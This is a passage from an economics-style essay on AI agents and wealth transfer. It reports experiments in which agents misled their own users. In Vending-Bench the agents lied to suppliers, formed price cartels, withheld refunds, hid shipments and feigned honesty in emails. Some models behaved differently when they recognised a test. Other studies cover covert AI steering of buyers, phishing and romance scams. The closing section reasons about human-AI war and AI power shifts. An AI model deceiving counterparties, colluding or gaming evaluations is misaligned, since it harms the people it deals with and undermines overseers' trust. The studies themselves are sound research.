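Competition can protect even a poor negotiator. If ten shops sell the same kettle, an agent only has to find the cheapest. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that agents could strengthen competition by making it easier to search. But they also describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to make searching easier but warn that they may make prices harder to compare.

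Competition helps less with one-off goods such as a particular flat, or when a firm quotes each customer a different price. It also helps only if the agent takes advantage of it. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk the price down to $35.

A better agent can also close the gap, whereas an equally capable adviser might still miss the flaw in the rigged securities described in the previous section. If an upgrade costs $20 a month and saves $2.45 per purchase, it pays for itself at nine purchases a month. Someone who makes only three would be right not to buy it, and people who can't see the loss may never consider it.

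The better agent need not be a larger model. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), special training raised the share of the gains that one model captured as a seller from 5 to 70 percent. But firms can train their agents too, and they usually have more sales data to train them on. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to give everyone a basic agent or to restrict agents to dealing with others of similar ability, but suggests that a solution is unlikely to come easily.

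Users could also stay involved. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* that agents earned 13.7 percent more on average when a simulated user guided them and had to approve the deal. Earnings did not rise when the user merely told the agent to go ahead. The drawback was that agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3 percent of games, for instance by misstating the other side's offer. Approval is a poor safeguard if the user has to rely on the agent's account of the deal.

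### A transfer without a plan

Gaining an advantage over a Haiku user cost almost nothing beyond running the stronger model. Nobody had to lie, hire a lawyer or break a rule, so there was little risk of punishment, though an agent's legal duties to its user might change that. The deals were easy to see, and employees could read the haggling in two of the four markets on Slack, but they couldn't tell from a single conversation what a better agent would have got.

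Most of what the weaker side lost went to the other side. The same person got the bicycle at either price, and the $27 difference went from one party to the other. Liang and Xu found that pairs of unequal models captured 96.8 percent of the possible gains, compared with 96.1 percent for equal pairs, so the weaker side's loss barely reduced the total. Weak agents could also destroy value by missing good trades. The mixed markets in Project Deal produced fewer deals than the all-Opus ones, an average of 182 against 209, but the two all-Opus markets differed by 46 deals, so that gap may be chance.

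Project Deal was a small test under friendly conditions. The volunteers were Anthropic employees who traded cheap goods with colleagues and spent the company's money. People would probably check more carefully before selling a house. On the other hand, none of the agents had hostile aims, and a firm that trained its agents to exploit customers might open a much larger gap. Anthropic has since replaced both models, but better agents would help customers only if their own agents kept up with the agents of the firms they buy from.

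In the experiment, AI agents also represented people on both sides of each deal, so whatever one employee lost went to another. A coin toss decided who got the weaker agent, and many people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. In an ordinary economy, the same firms could have the better agent year after year, and their gains would accumulate instead of evening out.

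## Vending-Bench: AI agents that deceive trading partners

Agents in Project Deal did not have to lie to get better prices, but many agents do lie in *Vending-Bench 2*, a business simulation from Andon Labs. The San Francisco startup, which tests AI systems, publishes extracts from the agents' private reasoning next to their emails, so readers can compare what an agent told a supplier with its reasoning.

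### One machine for a simulated year

A model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or deliver something other than what they promised, and even good ones can go out of business. Unhappy customers write to demand refunds. Andon Labs scores the model only on its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs, usually five.

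In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score. The agents know their rivals are AIs but see only human pseudonyms, according to Inc. Russia. They can also report a rival to management, which never intervenes. Every complaint gets the same automated reply, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) quotes: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon."

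Balances from the two versions aren't comparable, because machines in the Arena take customers from one another.

### False loyalty, dependence and broken truces

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,018 in the single-player test in February 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made $5,478. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", and got a 40 percent discount. But it had bought from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order, as the community site Claude World recounts.

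Suppose the supplier pays 55 cents for an item and lists it at $1, but charges 60 cents to a customer who promises to buy 500 a month. If the customer keeps the promise, the supplier earns 5 cents on each item, or $300 a year. If the promise is a lie and the customer orders 500 only once, the supplier earns $25 instead of the $225 it would have earned at the list price.

Opus 4.6 also offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it, according to Inc., and it listed "Refund Avoidance" among the successes in its review of the year. In the Arena, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the model steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later.

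Opus 4.8, which came out in May, was much more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception of the earlier kind, but the model still fixed prices, though less often. After one price-fixing agreement, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It also made far less money than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

Deception returned in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model told a supplier about a lower quote from a competing distributor that did not exist. Fable 5 also proposed every cartel in its five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In separate simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. That difference is suggestive, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in ten.

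One of Fable 5's ideas was to become a competitor's wholesaler, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Suppose the competitor pays its current wholesaler $1.50 for a drink and Fable 5 offers the same drink at $1.30. If the competitor drops the wholesaler and buys from Fable 5 instead, Fable 5 can withhold the next delivery unless the competitor raises its shelf prices. The competitor then has to comply or leave its machine empty until it finds another supplier.

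At first the rival loses nothing from this. It gets cheaper drinks and agrees to every purchase. Jefferson's trading houses also sold at cost, and the tribes lost land only later, once they were in debt. A court that looked at any single sale of drinks would see a good deal for the buyer.

Inc. Russia reports that in July, Claude Opus 5 offered rivals wholesale discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although its job was to run one.

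Opus 5 averaged $11,182 on the single-player leaderboard, then a record, though TechRepublic attributes that figure to the competitive test, the Arena. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5 finished second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with $3,200. Opus 5 joined or proposed cartels in all six Arena games and broke 11 truces with its rivals, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

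Sol immediately broke one of its two price agreements. It persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price the next day, Sol complained to the management and demanded a fine or disqualification.

Days before these results became widely known, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, since a model that behaves well in a developer's tests may still behave badly when it has a year to make money.

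### Lies with the true price in view

Andon Labs tested three newer models in September and found that none of them colluded on prices but all three deceived suppliers (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a wrong number as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see as it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

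Opus 5.5 met this standard in an email to a new supplier. It multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. For example, it claimed to have paid 95 cents for a can of Coke that had cost about $1.20. It also claimed that the distributor had supplied it for months, when the relationship had lasted about three weeks.

In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

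GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote itself a standing instruction in its notes to hide duplicate shipments.

### Whether cheating made them richer

The inference that profit-seeking agents will cheat is tempting, because so many of these did. If cheating were the main route to profit, however, the liars should have finished richer. These are the single-player averages of nine models whose dealings with suppliers Andon Labs has described:

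| Model | Average final balance | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The six models known to have lied average about $10,700. The other three, which include the model with the most money, average about $10,900. This comparison is crude because those three all come from OpenAI and the models differ in many ways besides honesty.

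GPT-5.5's win over Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer who asked, while Opus 4.7 invented quotes and refunded nobody. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicised the result. GPT-5.5 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but still took part in some price cartels. The result also didn't hold in the single-player test, where Opus 4.7 made about $3,400 more.

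Opus 4.8 was honest and did badly, but most of its losses had little to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it overpriced its Coke, justifying this as "premium positioning". When Andon Labs reran it with less reasoning, it did much better, perhaps because it filled up its working memory less often.

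Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and some of that gap could be due to invented price quotes. It's unclear from these runs how much, since Opus 4.7 may simply have haggled harder. A better test would run the same model many times and, in half of the runs, instruct it never to state a false price.

Refusing refunds, by contrast, saved Opus 5 very little. TechRepublic reports that it refunded customers $8.54 over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. If both figures cover all six games, Opus 5 saved about $108 a game by refunding less than Sol. That is 1.5 percent of its final balance, which a company that cared about its reputation would gladly have paid.

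### Orders, punishment and make-believe

The agents were at least partly following Andon Labs' instructions. The instructions made the bank balance the sole measure of success, and according to BusinessDay, Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it takes to maximise it. A person given those orders in a board game would bluff too. In a separate benchmark cited by TechRepublic, in which AI models manage other AIs, a plain instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Some of the cheating in Vending-Bench would probably disappear if the instructions forbade it.

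That is only moderately reassuring, because many real firms set sales targets without listing which lies are forbidden, and GPT-6 Astra did not lie even without such a list.

Nobody punished the agents for cheating, either. In the formula from the first section, where expected profit is V − C − pL, the chance of punishment p was zero, so any lie that gained more than it cost was profitable. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computing, and that it could see no clear penalty for doing so.

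A real penalty might have changed some of this behaviour. Opus 4.8 turned down one price agreement because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thought it refused such deals mostly out of fear of consequences rather than ethics. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had talked about integrity instead. Fear works well where enforcement is good, but it gives an agent no reason to be honest where nobody is likely to catch it.

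Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs suggests, while calling this speculative, that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm the act does. If that is right, such an agent would avoid crude theft and prefer to take things in the ways victims find hardest to notice.

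The hardest objection to answer is that the models often knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 thought it reasonable not to pay a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Lying to a simulated supplier harms nobody, and a model that understands this might still be honest with a real one.

Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, has replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that nobody has shown that today's models can. Inc. Russia reports that he doesn't think the artificial setting is a reason to dismiss the results, although the researchers accept that Vending-Bench provides observations more than a firm basis for ranking models. His reply is a good reason not to trust these agents with real suppliers yet, but it doesn't show that they would cheat real suppliers at a similar rate.

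Knowing that it is being tested can also make a model behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a different experiment, which tempts models to cheat on a task. When an added line told Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark, it cheated in 7 percent of attempts instead of 34. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57 to 53 percent. Good behavior in an obvious simulation would therefore be weak evidence of how a model like Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

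Fable 5.2 has since taken Vending-Bench and finished 12th. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, the model recognised the test and remembered the paper about it, including how the simulation calculates demand. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and doubted that its trading partners were real businesses. It placed only small orders and so missed out on wholesale prices.

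### Shops with real customers

A year before Opus 5's truces, Claude more often got the bad deal. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were much the same as in the simulation. It had to stock popular products, make a profit, and keep its balance from falling below zero. But its customers were real people, who messaged it on Slack and talked it into losing money.

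Journalists got a similar result that December, when Claude ran a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal with a second AI agent as its chief executive. Claude started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and Futurism says these decisions ruined the business.

The models have improved a great deal since then, but their position in the simulation has improved too. A customer in Vending-Bench can do little more than email a complaint, and the agent can leave it unread, however persuasive it is. In a real office, customers who never got refunds would tell their colleagues and stop buying. Real suppliers could also warn each other about a customer who promises to buy 500 units a month from each of them.

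Newer evidence from real commerce suggests that AI agents still struggle to find customers they could deceive. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. By early December 2026, the 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales in total and lost about $2,700. One of them, which prints funeral programmes at short notice, had made two sales and lost $503. Selling is far easier in a simulation where potential customers always walk past the vending machine.

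Still, a firm that already has customers and suppliers could hand its purchasing to an agent tomorrow. The agent wouldn't need to find anyone.

### What suppliers could not see

To invent a quote, the agent only has to write one sentence. Running GPT-6 Sol for a simulated year costs about $104 in fees, and running Opus 5.5 costs $476, whether or not the agent lies. Outside the simulation, there would also be legal risk. Misstating a rival's price to get a discount can amount to misrepresentation. Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors anyway.

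How easily a victim could detect the cheating depends on its form. A customer who doesn't receive a refund knows it, and Opus 5 found out about the $2.14 water within a day, though neither had anyone to appeal to. The supplier who matched the fake $1.00 quote was less able to detect the cheating, because the email looked like ordinary haggling and the price was plausible. Andon Labs could identify the lie only because it had the earlier invoices and the model's reasoning, which the supplier did not have.

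NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 answered one cartel invitation with "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices" while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An investigator who had only the emails would have thought Fable 5 was the honest party.

A firm that deploys such an agent would normally hold these records but might never look at them. A single run of Vending-Bench produces between 60 and 100 million tokens of output, roughly as much text as 600 long novels, so in practice another AI would have to read them. To see the records, a supplier would need a reason to suspect something and then probably a court order. It would be easier to ask for the rival's invoice, though an agent that invents a price might also invent the invoice.

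False quotes directly destroy almost no value. If a soda sells for $1.00 instead of $1.35, the supplier loses 35 cents and the agent gains 35. Cartels do destroy some value, because higher prices make some customers stop buying. Suppose the machines sell 100 bottles of water a day at $1.80 and 80 at $2.15, and each bottle costs them $1.50. The higher price raises their profit from $30 to $52. The remaining buyers pay $28 more, and those who stop buying lose about $3.50 in benefit. Buyers therefore lose about $31.50 in total while the sellers gain $22, so about $9.50 of value is lost.

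The larger waste may come from distrust, as it did with the securities whose flaws buyers couldn't find. Fable 5.2 lost its bulk discounts by treating every supplier as a possible fake. Suppliers could come to distrust AI buyers too. If they learn that these buyers often invent competing quotes, they will stop cutting prices in response to any quote, and a truthful agent with a lower offer will have no easy way to prove it.

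## Experiments in which AI steers people's financial choices

The suppliers in Vending-Bench were part of a simulation, so nobody lost money to the agents' lies. Other researchers have tested whether AI can steer real people's decisions about money. It often can, but the stakes in these experiments were tiny, such as a hypothetical purchase, a click on a link, or a bonus of a dollar.

### Reasons, lies and manipulation

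Suppose an adviser earns a commission if a widow moves her savings into a certain fund. If he shows her the fund's fees and past returns, he is persuading her with reasons. If he says the government insures the fund when it doesn't, he is deceiving her. He could also manipulate her without saying anything false, by calling on the evenings when she is loneliest and hinting that her husband would have been sorry to see her hesitate. This is manipulative because it exploits her grief instead of giving her a reason to buy.

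Manipulation is the hardest of these methods to prove. An investigator can check a lie against the facts, but an adviser who plays on a widow's grief to sell her something may never have said anything untrue. She agreed to the purchase and may even be grateful to him, so probably nobody will complain. He may also have given her some good reasons to buy, and even she may not know what made her sign.

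*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, looked for manipulation both in conversations and in their results. An AI model labelled the replies that contained manipulative tactics. It was about 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent on difficult ones. On a small set of difficult replies, experts' labels agreed only slightly with the AI's, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Experts and laypeople agreed with each other no better than chance, scoring about −0.05. Courts can undo some contracts for undue influence, but a victim would struggle to prove manipulation that experts and ordinary readers can't consistently recognise.

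### Assistants with a hidden goal

Researchers need a comparison group because some people would make a bad choice even if no AI steered them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 233 people. Half of them chose between hypothetical products such as fitness trackers, and the rest dealt with emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend.

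In each shopping scenario, one product suited the buyer's needs and budget. The other three were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, one over budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated all four, discussed them with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated them again. One group got a neutral assistant, a second got one with a secret goal of steering them towards a particular bad option, and a third got one with the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

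People shifted to a harmful option in 28 percent of cases with the neutral assistant and 61 percent with the assistant that had only a hidden goal. (The paper's abstract gives 36 and 62 percent.) These figures include people who moved from one bad option to another, so the share who ended up favouring the best product may be a more useful measure. That share was about 48 percent with the neutral assistant and 15 percent with the hidden goal. Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference.

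Few shoppers seemed to notice the assistant's hidden goal. Of the 38 whose assistant had only a hidden goal, 87 percent found it helpful and five mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Eleven of the 38 whose assistant also had the tactics mentioned such signs. The researchers didn't ask participants directly whether the assistant had tried to manipulate them, so more of them may have been suspicious. Fewer shoppers found the assistant with tactics helpful than the neutral one (79 percent against 97.5 percent). This difference is statistically significant, although Sabour and colleagues describe the ratings as comparable across groups. Adding the tactics brought no measurable gain and may have made some people wary.

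Participants earned about £8 whatever they chose, and nobody had to buy a fitness tracker. People may follow advice more readily when a mistake costs them nothing.

### A dollar to invest

Akbulut and colleagues put a little money at stake. Their study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, of whom 3,309 divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. A control group read six cards that favoured one of the funds. The others chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one fund. In one AI group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

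American participants then received an extra dollar, which they could keep or stake on their chosen strategy. The researchers said the stake would double, stay the same or halve, depending on how the strategy would have done in the past. (They revealed afterwards that they had not invested anything.)

| Result | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
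| Moved much more into a promoted fund they already preferred | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Staked some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Asked to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |

The effect was much smaller when the choice involved real money. Talking to the AI nearly doubled the share of people who switched funds, but raised the share who staked part of their bonus by only 8 to 10 percentage points. The AI had no statistically significant effect on requests to see an adviser. These requests came closest to involving participants' savings, because the adviser would help them apply the strategy to their own finances.

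Staking the dollar wasn't necessarily a mistake, either. A participant could gain a dollar or lose 50 cents, so it was a good bet unless a fall was more than twice as likely as a rise. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that a conversation may have helped people engage with the details better than the cards did. A third AI group with no hidden goal would have helped separate the effects of steering and conversation.

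The model told not to deceive steered people's financial choices nearly as well as the one told to manipulate. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in a separate task about public policy, where 9 percent of the first model's replies and 30 percent of the second's contained them. So most of the influence may have come from ordinary one-sided argument. An AI agent trying to get people's money might not need to manipulate them if it could choose which true facts to mention.

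The finance results also show how hard it would be for an individual to prove harm, because an experiment can establish that an AI steers its customers without identifying which ones it steered. About 62 of every 100 people who talked to the manipulative model staked money, but about 52 would have done so after reading the cards instead. If the AI discouraged nobody from staking money, it changed the decisions of about ten people. Anyone who staked money and later complained would have only about a one in six chance of being among those ten.

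### A click and an app

Two other studies tested whether people would do what an AI asked when they didn't know an AI was involved. For one of them, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 108 older volunteers in California AI-written phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away private details. Twelve volunteers, or 11 percent, clicked on a link. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 18 percent.

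The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. But the experiment had no emails written by humans for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI made the phishing more effective. It also didn't test what people would do after clicking. One man who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently been about to lose money in a real scam until his bank declined the transaction.

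*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks or months becoming a victim's friend or partner and then recommends a fake investment. Participants texted for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

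Of the 22 people who finished, 46 percent installed the app the AI recommended and 18 percent installed the one the human recommended, which works out to ten people and four. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time if all four also installed the AI's app, and about 18 percent of the time if none of them did. The partners also recommended different apps, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for a productivity app over a puzzle game.

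Participants trusted the AI significantly more than their human partners on the study's overall measure, and sent it between 70 and 80 percent of their messages. One participant called the AI's company "almost addictive". The human partners had only six hours of training, though, so an experienced scammer might have done better.

### Why long acquaintance could matter more

A stranger who asks you for money has one message to overcome your suspicion. Someone who has talked to you every day for a month knows when you get paid and what you worry about, and you would feel rude asking them for proof. You might even ask them about an odd investment instead of asking your sister, who would have told you to avoid it.

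Official fraud figures are consistent with this. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) on internet crime lists $216 million in losses from 191,561 complaints about phishing and similar impersonation, or about $1,100 per complaint. Losses averaged about $40,000 per complaint for romance and similar confidence scams, and about $118,000 for investment fraud. The comparison is rough, because many phishing complaints probably involve no loss. But most of the investment losses, $7.2 billion of $8.6 billion, came from cryptocurrency schemes that the FBI describes as long-term scams relying on psychological manipulation.

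Befriending a target takes time, which limits how many people a human scammer can pursue. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed said scammers drop people who have little money or reply too rarely. Suppose a month of conversation costs $30 in labour and one target in 100 eventually pays. The scammer would need $3,000 from that person to break even. If an AI could hold the same conversation for $1, $100 would be enough, and people with small savings would become worth pursuing.

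When Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 scam insiders, many of them trafficking victims, AI had not replaced forced labour, mostly because forced labour was cheaper. In these accounts, senior staff took over when it was time to get the money, so people still did the step that matters most for expropriation, persuading someone to hand over their savings.

AI companions that some companies offer to people who know they are talking to an AI could produce a lawful version of the same problem. If a retired man talks to one every evening for a year and it recommends an annuity that pays its developer a commission, he might buy the annuity without comparing prices. The romance-baiting trial offers only indirect evidence about this, since it lasted a week and its participants thought the AI was a person.

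### How much fraud involves AI

Scammers persuade people to hand over their savings. The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of $3.5 billion in losses to imposter scams in 2025. It says that when victims move money to "protect" it, their losses are often limited only by how much money they have.

The FBI counted $20.9 billion in reported losses from all internet crime in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024. People over 60 lost $7.7 billion of that, up about 60 percent according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The FTC's total for scams was $15.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Many victims never report their losses, and the FTC has estimated that actual losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion.

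Only a small part of the reported losses has a known link to AI. The FBI classed 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of the total. AI-related investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 7 percent of all investment scam losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, which is still about 4 percent of its estimated total. The estimate raises both figures roughly sevenfold, so it is not independent evidence of a bigger role for AI.

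AI use is probably much more common than these complaints suggest, as the FBI acknowledges that its figures may be too low. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, which their victims would have had no way of knowing.

But a scammer's use of AI doesn't mean that AI caused the victim's loss. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies. Without ChatGPT, a victim who lost $50,000 might have lost just as much to a scammer with a human translator, or might never have heard from a scammer who couldn't write English. The 4 percent is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the losses that AI caused. It also isn't evidence about AI agents acting on their own, since people ran these scams.

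### Reasons to expect smaller effects

AI didn't always influence people. In the health part of the Google DeepMind study, participants could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. About 10 percent did so after reading cards and 10 to 11 percent after talking to the AI, so the conversation led to almost no extra purchases. The AI that was told not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Results varied by country, with India usually differing from Britain and the United States.

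Appeals to fear or guilt may also backfire. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their minds when the AI used such appeals. This is only a correlation, and the AI may have used them when someone was already resisting.

The influence might also fade. Sabour et al. and Akbulut et al. both measured choices straight after the conversation, so we don't know what participants thought a week later. Fading would protect someone who has to keep making payments, because they could stop, but it would do little for someone who has already signed away a house.

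Distrust of AI could also protect people, but these experiments give little sign that it does. Participants in both studies knew they were talking to an AI and often followed it anyway. Sabour and colleagues found that harmful shifts were less common with emotional problems than with shopping, and suggest that people rely less on AI in personal matters. But the same was true with the neutral assistant. The hidden goal added about 30 percentage points in both areas, so people don't seem to have been much better at resisting it when the problem was emotional.

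In the shopping scenarios, people moved to a better choice in 32 percent of cases with the neutral assistant, compared with about 5 percent when the assistant had a hidden goal. This suggests that an assistant working for the customer could talk some people out of a bad purchase, though the experiment didn't have it argue against a manipulative assistant. Warnings from people have also helped. The FBI says Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

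Developers have since released newer models, which may be more persuasive than the ones in these experiments but may also be more likely to refuse to manipulate people.

### What steering costs, and who notices

A firm can steer customers who already use its assistant at little cost. A few lines of instructions can give the assistant a hidden goal, and in the shopping experiment this worked as well as giving it a list of psychological tactics. Fraud is harder because criminals also have to launder the money and risk prison, although Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05 percent of romance-baiting scammers.

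Victims of investment fraud usually learn they have been defrauded when they try to withdraw their money, which is too late. Automatic filters may not warn them sooner. Gressel and colleagues tested three popular filters on romance-baiting conversations, and none flagged anything, apparently because the messages looked like ordinary friendly chat. Someone steered by an assistant into a lawful but unsuitable purchase may never find out, because the product arrives and works as described.

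Fraud mostly moves money from the victim to the scammer, but it also causes lasting distress, and romance-baiting relies on forced labour. Selling people things they don't need wastes resources more directly. Suppose an assistant talks someone into paying $200 for a fitness tracker that is worth $60 to them and cost $120 to make. The buyer loses $140 and the seller gains $80, so the sale destroys $60 of value.

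## Cost, detectability and destruction compared with force

None of the takers in the six cases had to fight for the property when they took it. The table compares what each method cost, who could detect it and how much value it destroyed. The last row covers seizure by force. Nobody lost savings in the AI experiments, so their rows show the probable results if someone used the same method for gain.

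| Case | Cost to the taker | Detectability | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allotment | Low, but only after expensive wars | Public, though officials hid some individual titles | Probably little at market prices, much that had no price |
| Enclosure | High, at about £12 an acre, but shared with the losers | Public | None on most estimates of output, though villagers lost fuel and a say in farming |
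| Rigged securities | Close to zero | Very low, perhaps even after the losses | Little directly, possibly a lot through distrust |
| Project Deal | The price of a better model | Deals visible, disadvantage hard to see | Almost none |
| Vending-Bench | One false sentence, plus legal risk outside the simulation | Low for invented quotes, high for unpaid refunds | Almost none from false quotes, some from cartels |
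| Steering by AI | A few lines of instructions | Low for lawful sales, usually too late for fraud | Little if only money moves, more if people buy things they don't need |
| Force | Weapons, losses and retaliation | Immediate | Often a large share |

The cheapest methods need only words or a rearranged list of assets, while enclosure needed surveyors, roads and fences.

The land cases were the easiest to detect, but the owners could do little to stop them. Buyers of a rigged security could refuse to buy it or sue the bank, but they don't know anything is wrong. So a taker can avoid punishment either by concealing the taking or by being too powerful to punish. A firm's AI agent would probably have to conceal it, at least at first.

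The methods in the first six rows destroy little value unless distrust spreads, so a taker that wants the assets intact has little reason to avoid them.

### What fighting costs

The economist Jack Hirshleifer treated fighting as an alternative to production, since resources used for weapons can't be used to make anything else. In a simple contest of the kind he studied, two sides want property worth 100. They spend x and y on fighting, and the first side wins with probability x/(x + y). If their costs are the same, each does best by spending 25. Together they spend half of what the property is worth, before counting any damage to it.

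Less is wasted on fighting as the contest becomes more one-sided. If one side can produce fighting strength at a tenth of the other's cost, each spends only about 8 to contest a prize worth 100. The stronger side then wins 91 percent of the time and expects to gain about 83. A big enough lead in weapons would therefore make seizure by force cheap.

Two sides that know roughly who would win can avoid the losses of war by agreeing on a division in advance, as the United States and the tribes often did. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which humans and AIs are equally likely to win a war that destroys a fifth of all resources. Each side expects to get 40 percent of the original resources by fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than that.

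In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational parties might fight anyway. Each side may bluff about its strength, so they disagree about who would win. Or one side may be unable to credibly promise to keep the bargain, especially if its power is growing.

The second problem could easily arise with AI. Suppose humans would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 20 percent chance in ten years, and war again destroys a fifth of everything. Fighting now is worth 64 out of 100 to humans. In ten years, the AIs could expect 64 from fighting and would have no reason to accept less, so humans would get at most 36. If nothing binds the AIs to give humans a larger share, and most of the value lies in the future, humans have a reason to attack first. Slow, lawful buying can shift power just as far, but there may never be a time when humans would rather fight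 than make one more ordinary sale.

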